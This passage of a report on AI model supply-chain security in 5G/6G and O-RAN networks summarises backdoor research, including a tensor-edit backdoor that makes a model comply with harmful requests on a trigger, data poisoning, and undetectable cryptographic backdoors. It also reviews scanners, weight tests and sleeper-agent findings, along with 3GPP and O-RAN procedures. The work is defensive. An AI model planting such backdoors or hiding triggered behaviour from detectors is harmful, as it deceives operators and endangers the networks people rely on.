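An attacker can also edit a finished model. Some recent open-weight models store part of what they have learned in large lookup tables. Short sequences of words in the input select rows from a table, and a gate, a number between 0 and 1, sets how strongly those rows affect the rest of the calculation. In *BadEngram*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) put a whole backdoor into this memory system without changing the rest of the model.

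The researchers began with a small model of 14.2 million parameters that chose between five tools. The trigger made it choose the attacker's tool 96.6 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent on matching inputs without the trigger. Its ordinary accuracy was 99.6 per cent. The researchers then traced the cause by restoring one part at a time. Putting back the clean rows that the trigger selected cut the attack's success rate to 0.15 per cent, and closing the gates cut it to 0.32 per cent. The trigger was still in the input each time, so the backdoor must have worked through the memory.

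They repeated the attack on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a 176-billion-parameter model that Alibaba released in August 2026. This time they left the lookup table unchanged and modified only six tensors that control how the model uses it. These contain 32.8 million parameters, or 0.019 per cent of the total. They aimed to make the model comply with harmful requests that it normally refuses.

On 115 requests from the HarmBench benchmark, the altered model complied with 47.8 per cent when the trigger was present and 0.9 per cent when it was not. On 50 requests from the AdvBench benchmark, the figures were 64.0 per cent and zero. The original model almost always refused, with or without the trigger. The altered model answered 84 of 100 ordinary factual questions correctly and the original answered 87, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

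Fogel and colleagues' backdoor was less dependable than ProjectDiscovery's, and they did not show that it could affect a telecom network. It matters for supply chains because it changed so little of the file. An integrity check that covered the main network's weights and the lookup table, but skipped the six connecting tensors, would have passed the altered model. The researchers wrote a checker that compares all the relevant files with a list signed by the publisher. It accepted the original model and rejected the altered one, but it cannot help if the publisher's model was already malicious when the publisher signed the list.

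Comparing a model with its parent has a similar limit. Six changed tensors stand out if an operator expects an exact copy of a public model. But fine-tuning can change every language tensor, as it did in OTel 2.0, and the six would not stand out among those changes.

### Poisoned data in a simulated communication system

*Security and Privacy in O-RAN for 6G* (Liang and Zhang, 2026) lists malicious data injection among the threats to open radio networks. An experiment on semantic communication demonstrates one such attack and a defence against it. In semantic communication, a neural network called an encoder reduces an image to a short list of numbers that represent its meaning. The sender transmits these numbers instead of every bit of the image, and a decoder at the receiving end rebuilds the image from them.

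*Detecting Backdoor Attacks via Similarity in Semantic Communication Systems* (Wei, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) considers a system that its provider first trains on its own data and then refines with data that users upload. An attacker only has to be one of those users. The researchers simulated this attack with MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits. They added a watermark to images of the digit 4 and relabelled them as 1, so that the model would learn to read any marked 4 as a 1. Poisoned images made up 5 to 50 per cent of the training data.

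The experiment used image files and no radio equipment. Wei and colleagues measured how well their detector found poisoned images. They did not report how often the backdoor worked or how accurate the poisoned model remained, and they did not measure any effect on a network. They are concerned that a vehicle could send a picture of a road sign and get the wrong label back.

Their detector assumes that the provider has a clean encoder and 10,000 images it trusts. It encodes the trusted images and averages the results into a single list of numbers, *V̄*. For each uploaded image, with encoding *V*, it then calculates the Mahalanobis distance

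*S* = √( (*V* − *V̄*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*V* − *V̄*) )

where Σ records how the trusted images vary. Dividing by this variation means that a difference counts for more if clean images rarely differ in that way. The detector flags an image when *S* is above a threshold.

The detector's results depend heavily on the threshold. With a threshold of twice the average distance of clean images, and 5 per cent of the data poisoned, the detector found every poisoned image and classified 96.46 per cent of all images correctly. The paper gives no false-alarm rate, but since the detector missed no poisoned images, all its errors were false alarms. It therefore flagged about 3.7 per cent of the clean images, and more than two in five of the images it flagged were clean.

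Setting the threshold at the largest distance among the trusted images removed the false alarms but let about a fifth of the poisoned images through. The reported accuracy is slightly too high for that many misses if 5 per cent of the images were poisoned, so the true share was probably a little lower. The best compromise was a threshold that 98 per cent of trusted images fell below. It caught every poisoned image and falsely flagged about 1 per cent of the clean ones.

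False alarms at that level do little harm when they only shrink the training set, as with digits, but they would matter more with network data. The days furthest from the average in a traffic log include those with storms, festivals and football matches, and a load forecaster trained without them would fail when the operator needed it most. Because the detector inspects training data, it can help an operator that trains its own models or collects data from others, but not one that receives only finished weights.

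The usual acceptance test for a finished forecasting model is its average error on past traffic, which a targeted backdoor can leave almost unchanged. The invented load-forecasting rApp would make 240,000 hourly forecasts a day for an operator with 10,000 cells. If a trigger made it forecast far too little load at five cells for three hours, only 15 forecasts would be wrong. Even if each were off by 50 percentage points, the average error across the network that day would rise by about 0.003 points. Meanwhile, the rApp could recommend switching off carriers at five busy sites.

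The attacker would still have to deliver the trigger, which for this rApp means getting a chosen pattern into the traffic measurements. That is harder than typing a phrase into a chat window, although someone with enough phones in one place could produce unusual traffic. A date would be an easier trigger if the model receives the calendar as an input, because the attacker would not have to send anything.

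### Scanners for finished models

Since tests of ordinary behaviour miss the backdoor, researchers have looked for traces left by planting it. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe a scanner they built at Microsoft that needs only the model's files and no knowledge of the trigger or its effect. The scanner relies on language models' tendency to memorise parts of their training data, and on the team's finding that backdoored models repeat poisoned examples more readily than clean ones.

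The scanner first gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message. The model continues as if it were writing the message, and often reproduces a poisoned example complete with the trigger. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings and collects the fragments that recur. It then inserts the fragments into ordinary prompts and ranks them on three signals. A real trigger tends to make the model's output more predictable. It makes the output very different from what the prompt produces alone. It also changes the attention pattern, a record of which words in the input influence which others, because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt.

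It does not have to recover the trigger exactly, because many backdoors respond to part of it. In one small model, one of the trigger's five tokens was enough.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors in models trained to give one fixed response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That is a good result, but with only 13 clean models, a scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 20 per cent would still have some chance of raising none. The scanner did less well on six models trained to write insecure code, where the response varies from prompt to prompt, and recovered a working trigger for most but not all of them.

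Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges the weakness with varied outputs and says the scanner works only where the user holds the weights. Microsoft tested it only on language models. The scanner's first step needs a model that writes text, so it could not be used unchanged on a traffic forecaster or an xApp that selects antenna settings.

A trigger may also be a subject or a tone of voice, with no fixed wording for the scanner to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor. The test did not use the complete scanner, which has a special opening and many generation settings, but the result suggests that some backdoors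 leak very little.

Another approach looks for the backdoor in the weights. The test in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) compares the changes that fine-tuning made to a suspect model with the changes in a set of clean models. It flags the suspect if its score is higher than that of every clean model held back to set the threshold. The test caught every backdoor in the study, but it also flagged two of six clean models trained with a quarter of the usual learning rate (the size of each training step). After the researchers rescaled the changes to a common size, it flagged none of the six and still caught all the backdoored models in that run.

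The correction worked, but this shows that a detector can mistake an unfamiliar training recipe for an attack. A supplier could run this test because it knows its recipe and can train clean models for comparison. An operator usually has one finished model and little idea of how the supplier trained it. The margins also shrank on other model families. On Qwen models, the weakest backdoor scored only 1.34 times the threshold, which the researchers had set from a single clean model.

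A detector can instead monitor the model while it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes experiments in which a simple classifier used a backdoored model's internal activity to detect when the model was about to misbehave. It scored above 99 per cent, where 50 is guesswork and 100 is perfect separation. Researchers had planted the backdoors themselves, so the score probably overstates the method's performance. The approach is attractive for a network because the detector raises an alarm when the trigger appears, so nobody has to guess the trigger in advance.

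Further training does not reliably remove hidden behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe how Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic put backdoored language models through standard safety training and found that the hidden behaviour survived. Training the models on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour made the backdoors harder to detect.

### A proof that some backdoors cannot be found

Each of these detectors might fail against a cleverer attacker, and each failure might lead to a better detector. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that in some settings defenders cannot eventually win this race, if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

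The proof is about classifiers that answer +1 or −1. An honest training algorithm, *Train*, produces a classifier *h*. The attacker has two algorithms of their own. *Backdoor* produces a classifier *h̃* and a secret key. *Activate* takes any input *x* and the key, and returns a slightly different input *x′* for which

*h̃*(*x′*) = −*h̃*(*x*)

The key therefore lets its holder reverse the classifier's answer for any input by changing the input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell whether a given classifier came from *Train* or from *Backdoor*. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a bank that hires a dishonest company to train a model for approving loans. The company could then sell applicants a tiny change to their application that guarantees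 approval.

The first construction works on any classifier, but it only evades testers who can do no more than query the model. It uses a digital signature, a value that only the holder of a private key can produce for a given message. The attacker adds a component that treats one part of the input as a message and another as its signature, and reverses the model's answer if the signature is valid. The signature can sit in the last digits of the input's numbers, where it barely changes their values.

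An ordinary input will practically never contain a valid signature. The tester would have to forge one to find even a single input on which the altered and original models disagree. Online banking and software updates rely on nobody being able to forge signatures. Seeing some triggered inputs does not help anyone make new ones. The construction can also survive further training by the customer. It is not guaranteed to fool someone who has the weights and can look for the component that checks signatures.

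The second construction is meant for that person and applies to Random Fourier Features, a method that passes the input through many random wave functions of the form cos(2π(*g*·*x* + *b*)) and then learns how much weight to give each one. Honest training draws each *g*, a list of numbers, from a normal distribution. The attacker draws it from a distribution that looks normal but has a hidden regularity in one secret direction, so a small change to the input in that direction reverses the waves and therefore the answer. Everything else, including the training data, is as the customer specified.

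Even a tester with the weights and the training data would have to distinguish the two distributions. This is a version of the Continuous Learning With Errors problem, which is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. The paper gives a similar construction for neural networks with one hidden layer, based on a different assumption.

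The theorem's stronger result covers two simple kinds of model, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether it extends to other popular training methods. The proof does not cover OTel 2.0, which has many layers. The theorem also concerns an expert attacker who controls the training process. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that backdoors planted by data poisoning would probably leave detectable traces, so the theorem is no reason for an operator to stop scanning for the kind that Souly and colleagues or ProjectDiscovery planted.

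The result means that even a very good test of the finished file cannot always replace trust in whoever trained it. In the second construction, a supplier could truthfully document its data, code and training method and still deliver a model with a backdoor, because the attack is entirely in the random numbers. To prevent this, someone other than the supplier would have to choose those numbers, and the supplier would have to prove that it used them. According to the paper, producing such a proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself, and it does not help when the customer also relies on the supplier to design the training.

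### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Two years later, Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan returned to the problem with other colleagues and reached a more hopeful result. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a user can sometimes remove hidden behaviour from a model without detecting it, and without doing harm if there is none. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see.

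The idea comes from older work on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program *P* adds and subtracts numbers that wrap around at some limit, as hours do on a clock, and gives wrong answers on a random 15 per cent of inputs. To add *x* and *y* safely, the user picks a random number *u* and asks the program for *x* + *u*, then *y* − *u*, and then the sum of those two answers, in which *u* cancels out. The program has handled three random-looking problems instead of the original one, so the chance that it got any of them wrong is at most about 45 per cent. The user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common answer, which becomes more reliable with every repetition. The user never needs to know which inputs the program gets wrong.

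A backdoored model is like the faulty program, since it is right on most inputs and wrong on a few that the attacker has chosen. Suppose the true relationship is nearly linear, so the correct answer is roughly a weighted sum of the input's numbers. To get a safe answer for an input *x*\*, the user queries the model at several random points that combine to give *x*\*, and combines the answers in the same way. Each point on its own looks like ordinary data, and the attacker can't have corrupted the answers for most ordinary data because the model would then fail a simple accuracy test.

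This improves on a remedy in the 2022 paper, which adds random noise to the input and averages the model's answers at nearby points. The older remedy is vulnerable because an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can corrupt the model's answers at all the points near the target.

The method only needs to query the model, so an operator could use it without the supplier's cooperation. It assumes nothing about the model except a level of accuracy that the user can check. Its other assumptions concern the true relationship that the model is supposed to have learned. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues have versions for relationships that are nearly linear or close to a polynomial, and for a class of yes-or-no functions that includes small decision trees. They also prove that no method of this kind can work for every sort of data. The user gets essentially the same answer a clean model would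 give, which can still be wrong if clean models are wrong about that input.

According to Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues treated planting and finding hidden behaviour as a game between an attacker and a defender, and found that the defender can win in some cases but not in others.

The method's assumptions are most likely to hold for the simplest telecom models. Tomorrow evening's load on a cell may well be close to a weighted sum of its load on earlier evenings, and the near-linear version could then protect the operator from a backdoored forecaster. But in that case the operator could also fit a linear forecast to its own logs and compare the two. The paper acknowledges this problem in general terms, since it requires any useful method to take fewer resources than training a new model. A short formula is very unlikely to describe the correct answers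 to questions about 3GPP standards, so the method offers no guarantee at present for a language model that advises engineers.

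## What telecom specifications require when a model changes hands

Tests of a finished model can miss a backdoor, so an operator also needs evidence from the companies that made the model and passed it on. Industry specifications can require those companies to provide it. For the 5G core, 3GPP has mostly regulated who may fetch a model. For the open RAN, the O-RAN ALLIANCE requires suppliers to sign their software and list its components, and its current requirements also mention training data.

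### Sharing models between vendors in the 5G core

Under Release 17 of the 3GPP specifications, the part of the NWDAF that applies models could get them only from the same vendor's training part, so operators had no standard way to use one company's models in another company's analytics software. The restriction also made it easy to assign responsibility, because a single vendor had supplied both parts.

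Release 18 lifted the restriction, and 3GPP's *Study on security aspects of enablers for network automation* (2023) covers the risks of doing so. The main concern was commercial, because models are generally proprietary and a vendor that puts one into shared storage wants to control who can read it. The shared storage in the core is the Analytics Data Repository Function (ADRF), which the study does not treat as fully trustworthy. The existing rules authorized a network function to use a whole service, such as retrieval from the ADRF. The ADRF could not check whether a model's producer had agreed to share it with that function.

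The two threats 3GPP listed are both leaks. An unauthorised function could retrieve a model, or a compromised repository could expose a model's algorithms and sensitive data. 3GPP did not list the threat of a compromised repository replacing a good model with a bad one, which would probably hurt the operator more. Nine of the study's 20 proposed solutions deal with moving or storing models, and all nine have titles about authorisation, transfer, storage or sharing.

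The study ends its analysis of model sharing with three requirements. One is that models "shall be protected" between the function that produces them and the function that uses them. This wording is broad enough to cover tampering. The other two concern permission to retrieve a model.

### The Release 18 procedure step by step

The resulting procedure is in Annex X.10 of TS 33.501, the main security specification for 5G. 3GPP's *Security aspects of enablers for Network Automation for 5G* (2023) contains the draft that China Mobile, Nokia, Ericsson, Huawei and others brought to a meeting in Gothenburg in August 2023.

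Suppose vendor A supplies the training function, and vendor B supplies an analytics function that uses A's models to predict load. The procedure also involves two other parts of the core, the ADRF and the Network Repository Function (NRF). The NRF is a directory of the core's functions and also issues access tokens. Each token identifies its holder and the service the holder may use, and it expires after a set time.

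Vendor A's training function first registers with the NRF and, for each type of analytics, lists the vendors that may retrieve its models. Vendor B's analytics function also registers and gives its own vendor ID.

The training function then sends the ADRF a request to store the model, optionally with a list of the individual functions that may retrieve it. Without a list, only the training function can retrieve the model. The model is stored encrypted unless the training function and the ADRF are part of the same system and belong to the same vendor and the same operator security domain.

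When B's function needs a load-prediction model, it queries the NRF for where to find one and requests a token. The NRF issues the token only if vendor B is on vendor A's list for that type of analytics. B's function presents the token to A's training function, which verifies it and selects a suitable model. If the model is in the repository, the training function has the repository add B's function to the model's list. The repository accepts this change only from the training function that stored the model. The training function then sends B's function the model's identifier and address.

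B's function still needs a second token, for the repository. The repository verifies that token, authenticates B's function, checks that the function is on the model's list and returns the address of the stored file. B's function then downloads the model and decrypts it.

These checks defend well against the leaks in the 2023 study. A competitor's function that is not on A's list gets no token, and a function with a valid token for the repository still cannot retrieve a model unless its producer has approved that function.

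However, all the checks protect vendor A. Vendor B and the operator, who would be harmed by a bad model, learn only that it came from a training function registered in the operator's network. The security procedure doesn't compare the file with a hash from its producer or require a record of the parent model or the training data. If vendor A had started from a parent that contained a backdoor, its model would pass every check.

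Other parts of the annex provide some protection against tampering. Network functions authenticate each other and use TLS, the protocol that also secures websites, so an attacker on the connection cannot alter a model unnoticed. But TLS protects each connection separately, so it does not protect a model while it is stored in the repository, possibly for months, between upload and download.

The NRF relies on the vendor ID that B's function gave at registration, and in the draft the editors had not decided whether authorisation needed that ID. They also had not decided how the training function and the repository would match each list of permitted functions to the right model.

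### Encryption and the operator's access to the weights

Under 3GPP's draft, each vendor decides how to encrypt its models, and "key distribution is not specified". Vendor B's function must therefore get vendor A's decryption key through a private arrangement. The operator and the suppliers have to agree, when they build the system, on who trusts whom with what.

Encryption may not reveal tampering. Some methods include an integrity check, so a changed file fails to decrypt. With others, changing part of the encrypted file changes the matching part of the decrypted model, and an attacker who already has a copy of the model could choose the new values. A vendor could use either type and still follow the draft.

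Encryption can also prevent the operator from checking a model for a planted backdoor or an undeclared parent model, because the scanners and tensor comparisons that might reveal them need the weights. If only vendors A and B hold the key, the operator cannot examine a file stored in its own network. A vendor has a legitimate interest in hiding its model from competitors, but an operator that accepts this arrangement gives up some of the few tests available to it. As a compromise, the vendor could give the key to an independent laboratory, which would test the model and give the operator the results and the file's hash.

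Companies can change a draft before 3GPP publishes it, and 3GPP regularly revises TS 33.501. An operator should check the encryption step in the version its contract names. If that version still leaves the encryption method and the keys to vendors, the contract has to specify an integrity check and state who can decrypt the model, including after the supplier goes out of business.

### Training data and joint training in the core

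Many NWDAF models are trained on data from the operator's own network, so the rules for collecting data also affect provenance. An NWDAF can collect data through an intermediary, the Data Collection Coordination Function. In the draft annex, the NWDAF sends a signed statement of its identity with the request, so the function that holds the data can check the identities of both the NWDAF and the intermediary. The network must also protect the data against alteration in transit.

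These rules establish which function supplied the data and that nobody changed it in transit, but not that the data was true. The NWDAF can collect data from applications on phones through an application server. If that server belongs to another company, the data passes through the Network Exposure Function, the core's gateway for outside companies. The gateway can verify the company's identity, but somebody could have falsified the measurements earlier, on the phone or on the company's server.

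When subscribers roam between two networks, the operators can exchange data and analytics about them, and each may restrict or anonymise what it sends. The draft leaves the method to each implementation. 3GPP's study noted that the combined data may be difficult to use if operators process their data differently. The history of a model trained on it would also be incomplete unless each operator recorded what it had removed or changed.

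Release 18 also lets several NWDAFs train one model together through federated learning. Each participant trains on its own data and sends the resulting model changes to a server, which combines them. Participants do not have to share their data, so no single party has seen all the data used to train the finished model.

The study found that an unauthorised participant could damage the shared model, a threat close to data poisoning. The draft procedure is meant to keep such participants out. Each participant registers the types of analytics it can help train and the vendors it will work with. The server finds participants through the NRF and requests a token, which the NRF grants if the server's vendor is on the participant's list. The participant verifies the token before joining. The draft has no separate check on the participant, because a participant can join only if the server selects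 it.

A legitimate participant with poisoned data would take part like any other. The procedure does not create a lasting record of which participants contributed to the model or in which training rounds, so an operator that wants one has to make the server keep it. Without that record, an operator that later learned one participant's data was poisoned would not know which models to withdraw.

The same study acknowledges that authentication is not enough, because an authenticated function may start to misbehave after data corruption or a configuration mistake, and the network can then no longer trust it. 3GPP wanted the network to detect such functions from signs like repeated failed access attempts or unusually high use of computing resources. A model that underestimates the load at a few sites would show neither sign.

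Newer work on AI services for applications, such as those that run factories or vehicles, still focuses on access. 3GPP's *Study on AIML Enablement Service Security* (2026), a February draft for Release 20, mainly covers authorising participants and securing access to models. One proposed solution would put the identifiers of datasets and permitted models into the token for a training request. Of these 3GPP procedures, this comes closest to naming a model's training data, but the token only gives permission for future training. It expires, and it does not prove which data the training used.

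### The argument over AI security in 6G

3GPP's security working group, SA3, has begun a 6G security study that could have addressed model provenance. Nokia's *Protecting every carriage of the 6G train* describes the August 2025 meeting where the group endorsed the study and its broad objectives. Before the meeting, Nokia had condensed members' suggestions into 15 possible tasks. Nokia's top three priorities included AI security, which it takes to cover data, AI agents and AI lifecycle management.

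According to Nokia, everyone agreed that AI security was important but disagreed about what to standardise and what to leave to each manufacturer. Nokia favoured standards. It noted that the United States, China and the European Union were taking different approaches to AI regulation, while 3GPP had to produce a single global standard.

In October, Huawei, its subsidiary HiSilicon, and Lenovo proposed a dedicated security area for AI. 3GPP's *Adding Security area for AI/ML security* (2025) contains their text, revised after the meeting. The area would have covered threats to and from the use of AI in 6G, authentication and authorisation of AI functions, the security of the AI architecture, and AI services that the core network offers to applications. A note excluded "the design and security of AI/ML algorithms" as specific to each implementation and outside 3GPP's scope. Someone at the meeting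 had asked whether the group should study the "black box" of the model, and the companies answered no, explaining that the note limited the work to interoperability.

There is a reasonable case for this limit. Equipment from different makers can work together if the makers agree on the messages it exchanges, without agreeing on what happens inside each box. Makers also change their models far more often than 3GPP publishes a release, so a rule about a particular algorithm could be out of date before anyone implemented it. Ericsson's *Designing 6G security* lists standardisation, development, deployment and operations as the four processes on which mobile security depends. On that view, a supplier should vet its training data during development and an operator should vet the model during deployment.

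This argument is weaker for provenance than for algorithms. Suppose an operator receives a model from vendor A and runs it in vendor B's software. B's software can verify the model's hash and read the name of its parent only if A and B use the same format. This is an interoperability problem of the kind 3GPP was founded to solve, and 3GPP could define the format without specifying how the model works. The Release 18 procedure already has a standard field for the vendors that may retrieve a model, and a field for the model's parent would be no more intrusive.

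In Goa in February 2026, SA3 members merged six competing proposals for an AI security area into one with 14 backers, including Nokia, Ericsson, Huawei, ZTE, China Mobile and the Dutch operator KPN. The resulting document, 3GPP's *SA#NEW- AI Security* (2026), no longer includes the October note about algorithms, but its scope is not much wider. It covers the security and privacy of the AI mechanisms in two other 3GPP studies, on 6G architecture and on support for applications, and follows their progress. If those studies do not deal with where models come from, SA3 will have little reason to do so in the security area.

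3GPP's *Tdoc List* (2026), the record of the meeting's documents, marks even this cautious proposal as "noted", meaning that the group took account of it without approving it. A proposal for an area on data security was also noted, although eight companies had backed it. The record does not give the reasons.

The merged proposal had listed AI security as the seventh area. 3GPP's *Study on Security for the 6G System* (2026), the draft that followed the meeting, has seven areas, but none is AI, and the seventh is data collection for security monitoring. The study was still at an early stage, and even its approved key issues mostly had "N/A" or "TBD" where the threats and requirements should be.

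The members also disagreed about whether the study should include an attacker model, a description of what the designers assume an attacker can do. Ten participants supported removing the annex containing it and nine supported keeping it, so Ericsson agreed to provide an example before the group decided. For model provenance, the central question would be whether the attacker can control a supplier. The Release 18 procedure mostly guards against functions that try to take a model without permission. Designers who also assumed a dishonest or compromised supplier would have to add checks on the model itself.

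In April 2026, Ericsson was still writing that SA3 "will define" standards for the security of AI systems and align them with 3GPP's other AI studies. Those studies were far from finished in July, when *Shaping the Future of Connectivity* (Kheirkhah, 2026), a GSMA presentation, described three competing positions on where to put AI in the 6G core. One would add new functions that act as AI agents, another would build AI into existing functions, and the third would put all AI in a separate domain and keep it out of the functions that carry data.

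Whether AI is built into existing functions or given a separate domain would affect how an operator checks models. If it were built in, models would arrive inside ordinary software releases, where operators already find them hard to see. A separate domain would give the operator one boundary at which to inspect every incoming model. The architecture study also covers how the core trains and distributes models and how it uses "trusted" AI capabilities from outside applications, though somebody will have to decide what makes those capabilities trusted.

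Kheirkhah reported more agreement on operator control, which would apply whichever design 3GPP chooses. Operators would be able to override AI across the network or in a single function, fall back to another method when AI performs badly, and run the core without any AI. These controls would help an operator limit the damage from a model it already knows is bad, but they would not help it detect one.

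Suppliers do not have to comply with any of this yet. According to Jain and Chen's *3GPP Release 20* (2026), the 6G part of that release consists only of studies. Binding specifications will come with Release 21, for which 3GPP has approved its first 6G work item, according to GSMA's *6G Progress Report* (2026). Until then, there is time to add a provenance record to the 6G core.

### What O-RAN suppliers must deliver

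An open RAN may run applications from many companies on one platform, so the O-RAN ALLIANCE has had to pay more attention to how software is delivered. In an article on its security work, it lists the requirements that are mandatory across the architecture, based on specifications from February 2026. The vendor must sign each application, and the SMO must validate the signature. Every software delivery must include a signed software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of its components. The vendor signs the SBOM, which must contain at least the minimum content set by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). Suppliers must also document known vulnerabilities in their applications and operating systems.

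For the invented load-forecasting rApp, package signing closes one gap that the 5G core procedure leaves open. If the supplier signs the container, weights and configuration as one package and somebody replaces the weights before they reach the operator, the signature no longer matches and the SMO should reject the package. Most of the fake models on Hugging Face would also fail this check, because their publishers had no key that an operator's SMO would recognise.

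The check validates only what the signature covers. If the supplier signed only the container and the rApp downloaded its weights after installation, the SMO would have validated the program but not the model. A check at installation would also miss a later change to the configuration file.

The protection that signing provides also depends on the supplier's own security. An attacker who got into an rApp supplier's automated build, as attackers did with LiteLLM's, could produce a malicious package with a valid signature.

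An operator may want to retrain the forecaster on its own traffic, and the O-RAN ALLIANCE encourages this by listing "model agility via retraining" among its AI controls. But retraining changes the weights, so the supplier's signature no longer applies. The operator would have to sign the new version itself and keep a record linking it to the version it received. Otherwise it might have to switch off signature validation for the model it relies on most.

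The SMO needs a set of trusted keys to validate signatures. In a traditional RAN, the single vendor usually handled the certificates that tie keys to their owners. A multi-vendor network needs common rules for issuing, renewing and revoking certificates. The O-RAN ALLIANCE has defined requirements for these tasks on O-RAN network elements, and several of its working groups planned to refine the details in 2026. Keys for signing applications need common rules too. If a supplier discovers that its key was stolen, every operator has to quickly stop trusting it.

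### Does O-RAN cover training data?

The O-RAN ALLIANCE's mandatory requirements for AI include "secure data sourcing, sanitization, and transformation" and "data poisoning prevention", as well as model integrity, confidentiality, authentication and authorisation. The criticism that O-RAN's security specifications give no guidance on vetting training data is therefore out of date, if taken literally.

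However, the article names these controls without explaining how a supplier should check a data source, how much evidence is enough or who has to see it. These gaps matter most when the supplier has already trained the model. The company behind the invented rApp could state that it obtained its traffic data securely from another operator, and the buyer would have no dataset to inspect. The signed SBOM might not help either, because the NTIA wrote the minimum contents of an SBOM for software components. An SBOM could meet that minimum without mentioning the dataset or the parent model.

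Since scanners can miss hidden behaviour, an operator also cannot confirm from the weights that a supplier prevented data poisoning. It could instead ask for evidence such as who could add training data, how the supplier filtered it and what the filter rejected. The criticism therefore still holds in part, because O-RAN tells suppliers to vet their data but an operator still needs a way to verify that they did.

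The AI list has 14 entries, which include both goals, such as a robust model, and techniques that suit only some models. Differential privacy, for example, limits what a model can reveal about any single training record, usually by adding noise, and can make the model less accurate. This loss may be worthwhile for a model trained on subscribers' movements, but the technique is less useful for a forecaster trained on total traffic per cell. The article presents the whole list as mandatory without explaining how the entries apply to different models.

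Some of the techniques for meeting the security requirements also give a supplier more ancestor models to declare. In distillation, a developer trains a new model to imitate the answers of an existing one. The new model may inherit faults from the old one without sharing any of its weights, as OTel 2.0 might have from Phi-4. Ensemble methods combine the answers of several models, each with its own parent and data.

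O-RAN's rules for network connections give some assurance about data that an operator collects itself. Base stations send measurements to the faster RIC over the E2 interface, where an encrypted connection proves which node sent them and prevents changes on the way. Protection is weaker on the link between the radio unit and the equipment that processes its signals. Operators can encrypt that link with the MACsec standard, but this is optional for most of its traffic. An attacker with access to an unprotected link might be able to distort the signals that base-station measurements depend on, and therefore the data that a model learns from.

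### The remaining gaps and the assurance scheme

The O-RAN ALLIANCE acknowledges some of the gaps in its specifications. It has compared them with a zero trust maturity model from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Zero trust means verifying each access request instead of trusting anything already inside the network. During 2025 the security group strengthened its rules on application packages and on protecting data and models. It still lists supply-chain protections and the data operators need to inventory their equipment and software among the areas that need more specifications.

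The inventory gap limits what the other controls can achieve. A signature confirms the origin of a package when it arrives, but after a network fault, an operator also needs an accurate inventory to know which version of which model was running at each site. The log requirements help a little, since each entry must have a time and identify the O-RAN element that produced it. If an entry identifies the RIC but not the model version, engineers still can't tell from it which version was running.

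Operators' priorities may partly explain the gaps. In early 2025 the O-RAN ALLIANCE asked its operator members about their deployment priorities. The six security priorities that emerged concerned encrypted interfaces, the radio link, the cloud platform, certificates, zero trust and a product certification scheme. None was specifically about AI models or their training data.

The O-RAN ALLIANCE is developing the certification scheme with the GSMA. The scheme will use the GSMA's Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme (NESAS), in which auditors review how a vendor develops its products and laboratories test the products. For O-RAN, the tests will follow security assurance specifications, which describe how to check a particular type of equipment against the O-RAN requirements. An outside tester could then certify a vendor's product, so each operator would not have to repeat the work.

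The article describes the programme as established in 2025 but also lists establishing it as a task for 2026. The partnership was in place, but much of the testing material was still to come. The plan's first three specifications cover the radio unit, the distributed unit (which handles part of the baseband processing) and the SMO. They do not cover the RIC, although RIC applications have their own assurance profile.

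Certifying the SMO would still be useful for model supply. A laboratory could check that it rejects an unsigned package, a package with one altered byte and a package signed with a revoked key. Passing these tests would give operators good reason to rely on the SMO's signature checks. The tests would not show whether a correctly signed model was trained on poisoned data.

The audit of the vendor's development process is better suited to that question. An auditor can ask to see how a supplier chose a parent model, whether it pinned the version, and who could change the training data. But NESAS was developed for network equipment, and the article mentions no plan to include questions about training in the audits.

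Such requirements usually become binding through contracts. ETSI and ATIS, standards bodies in Europe and North America, have published the four main O-RAN security documents, which gives operators a formal text to cite. The O-RAN ALLIANCE keeps revising its own editions, and its requirements document had reached version 14.0 by February 2026. A contract that cites only "O-RAN security" could leave the operator and the supplier disagreeing about whether the AI controls apply.

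Monthly updates, such as those to the load-forecasting rApp, are another difficulty, because retesting every release might take longer than the release stays in use. An audit of the supplier's process would stay relevant for longer, provided the supplier can show that it followed the process for each new model.

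## What signatures and attestations prove

A supplier can use signed records to show, with little effort, that it followed its audited process for each monthly release. The simplest record is a digital signature, which O-RAN already requires on application packages. An attestation is a signed statement about how someone made a file or what a machine is running.

### How model signing works

To sign a file, the signer computes its hash and combines the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the key's holder approved exactly that file.

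A model usually consists of several files, including the weights, the configuration and, for a language model, the chat template. If a supplier signed each one separately, someone could combine the weights from one release with the configuration from another, and every signature would still be valid. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) gives this as one reason ordinary file signing suits models badly.

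The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has a format for signing a model's files as a set. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. A program hashes every file in the model and writes the hashes into a list, called the manifest. It signs the manifest once and saves the signature in a separate file, so the model does not change. The signer can use an ordinary private key, a certificate from a company's own certificate authority, or a "keyless" method that avoids long-lived keys.

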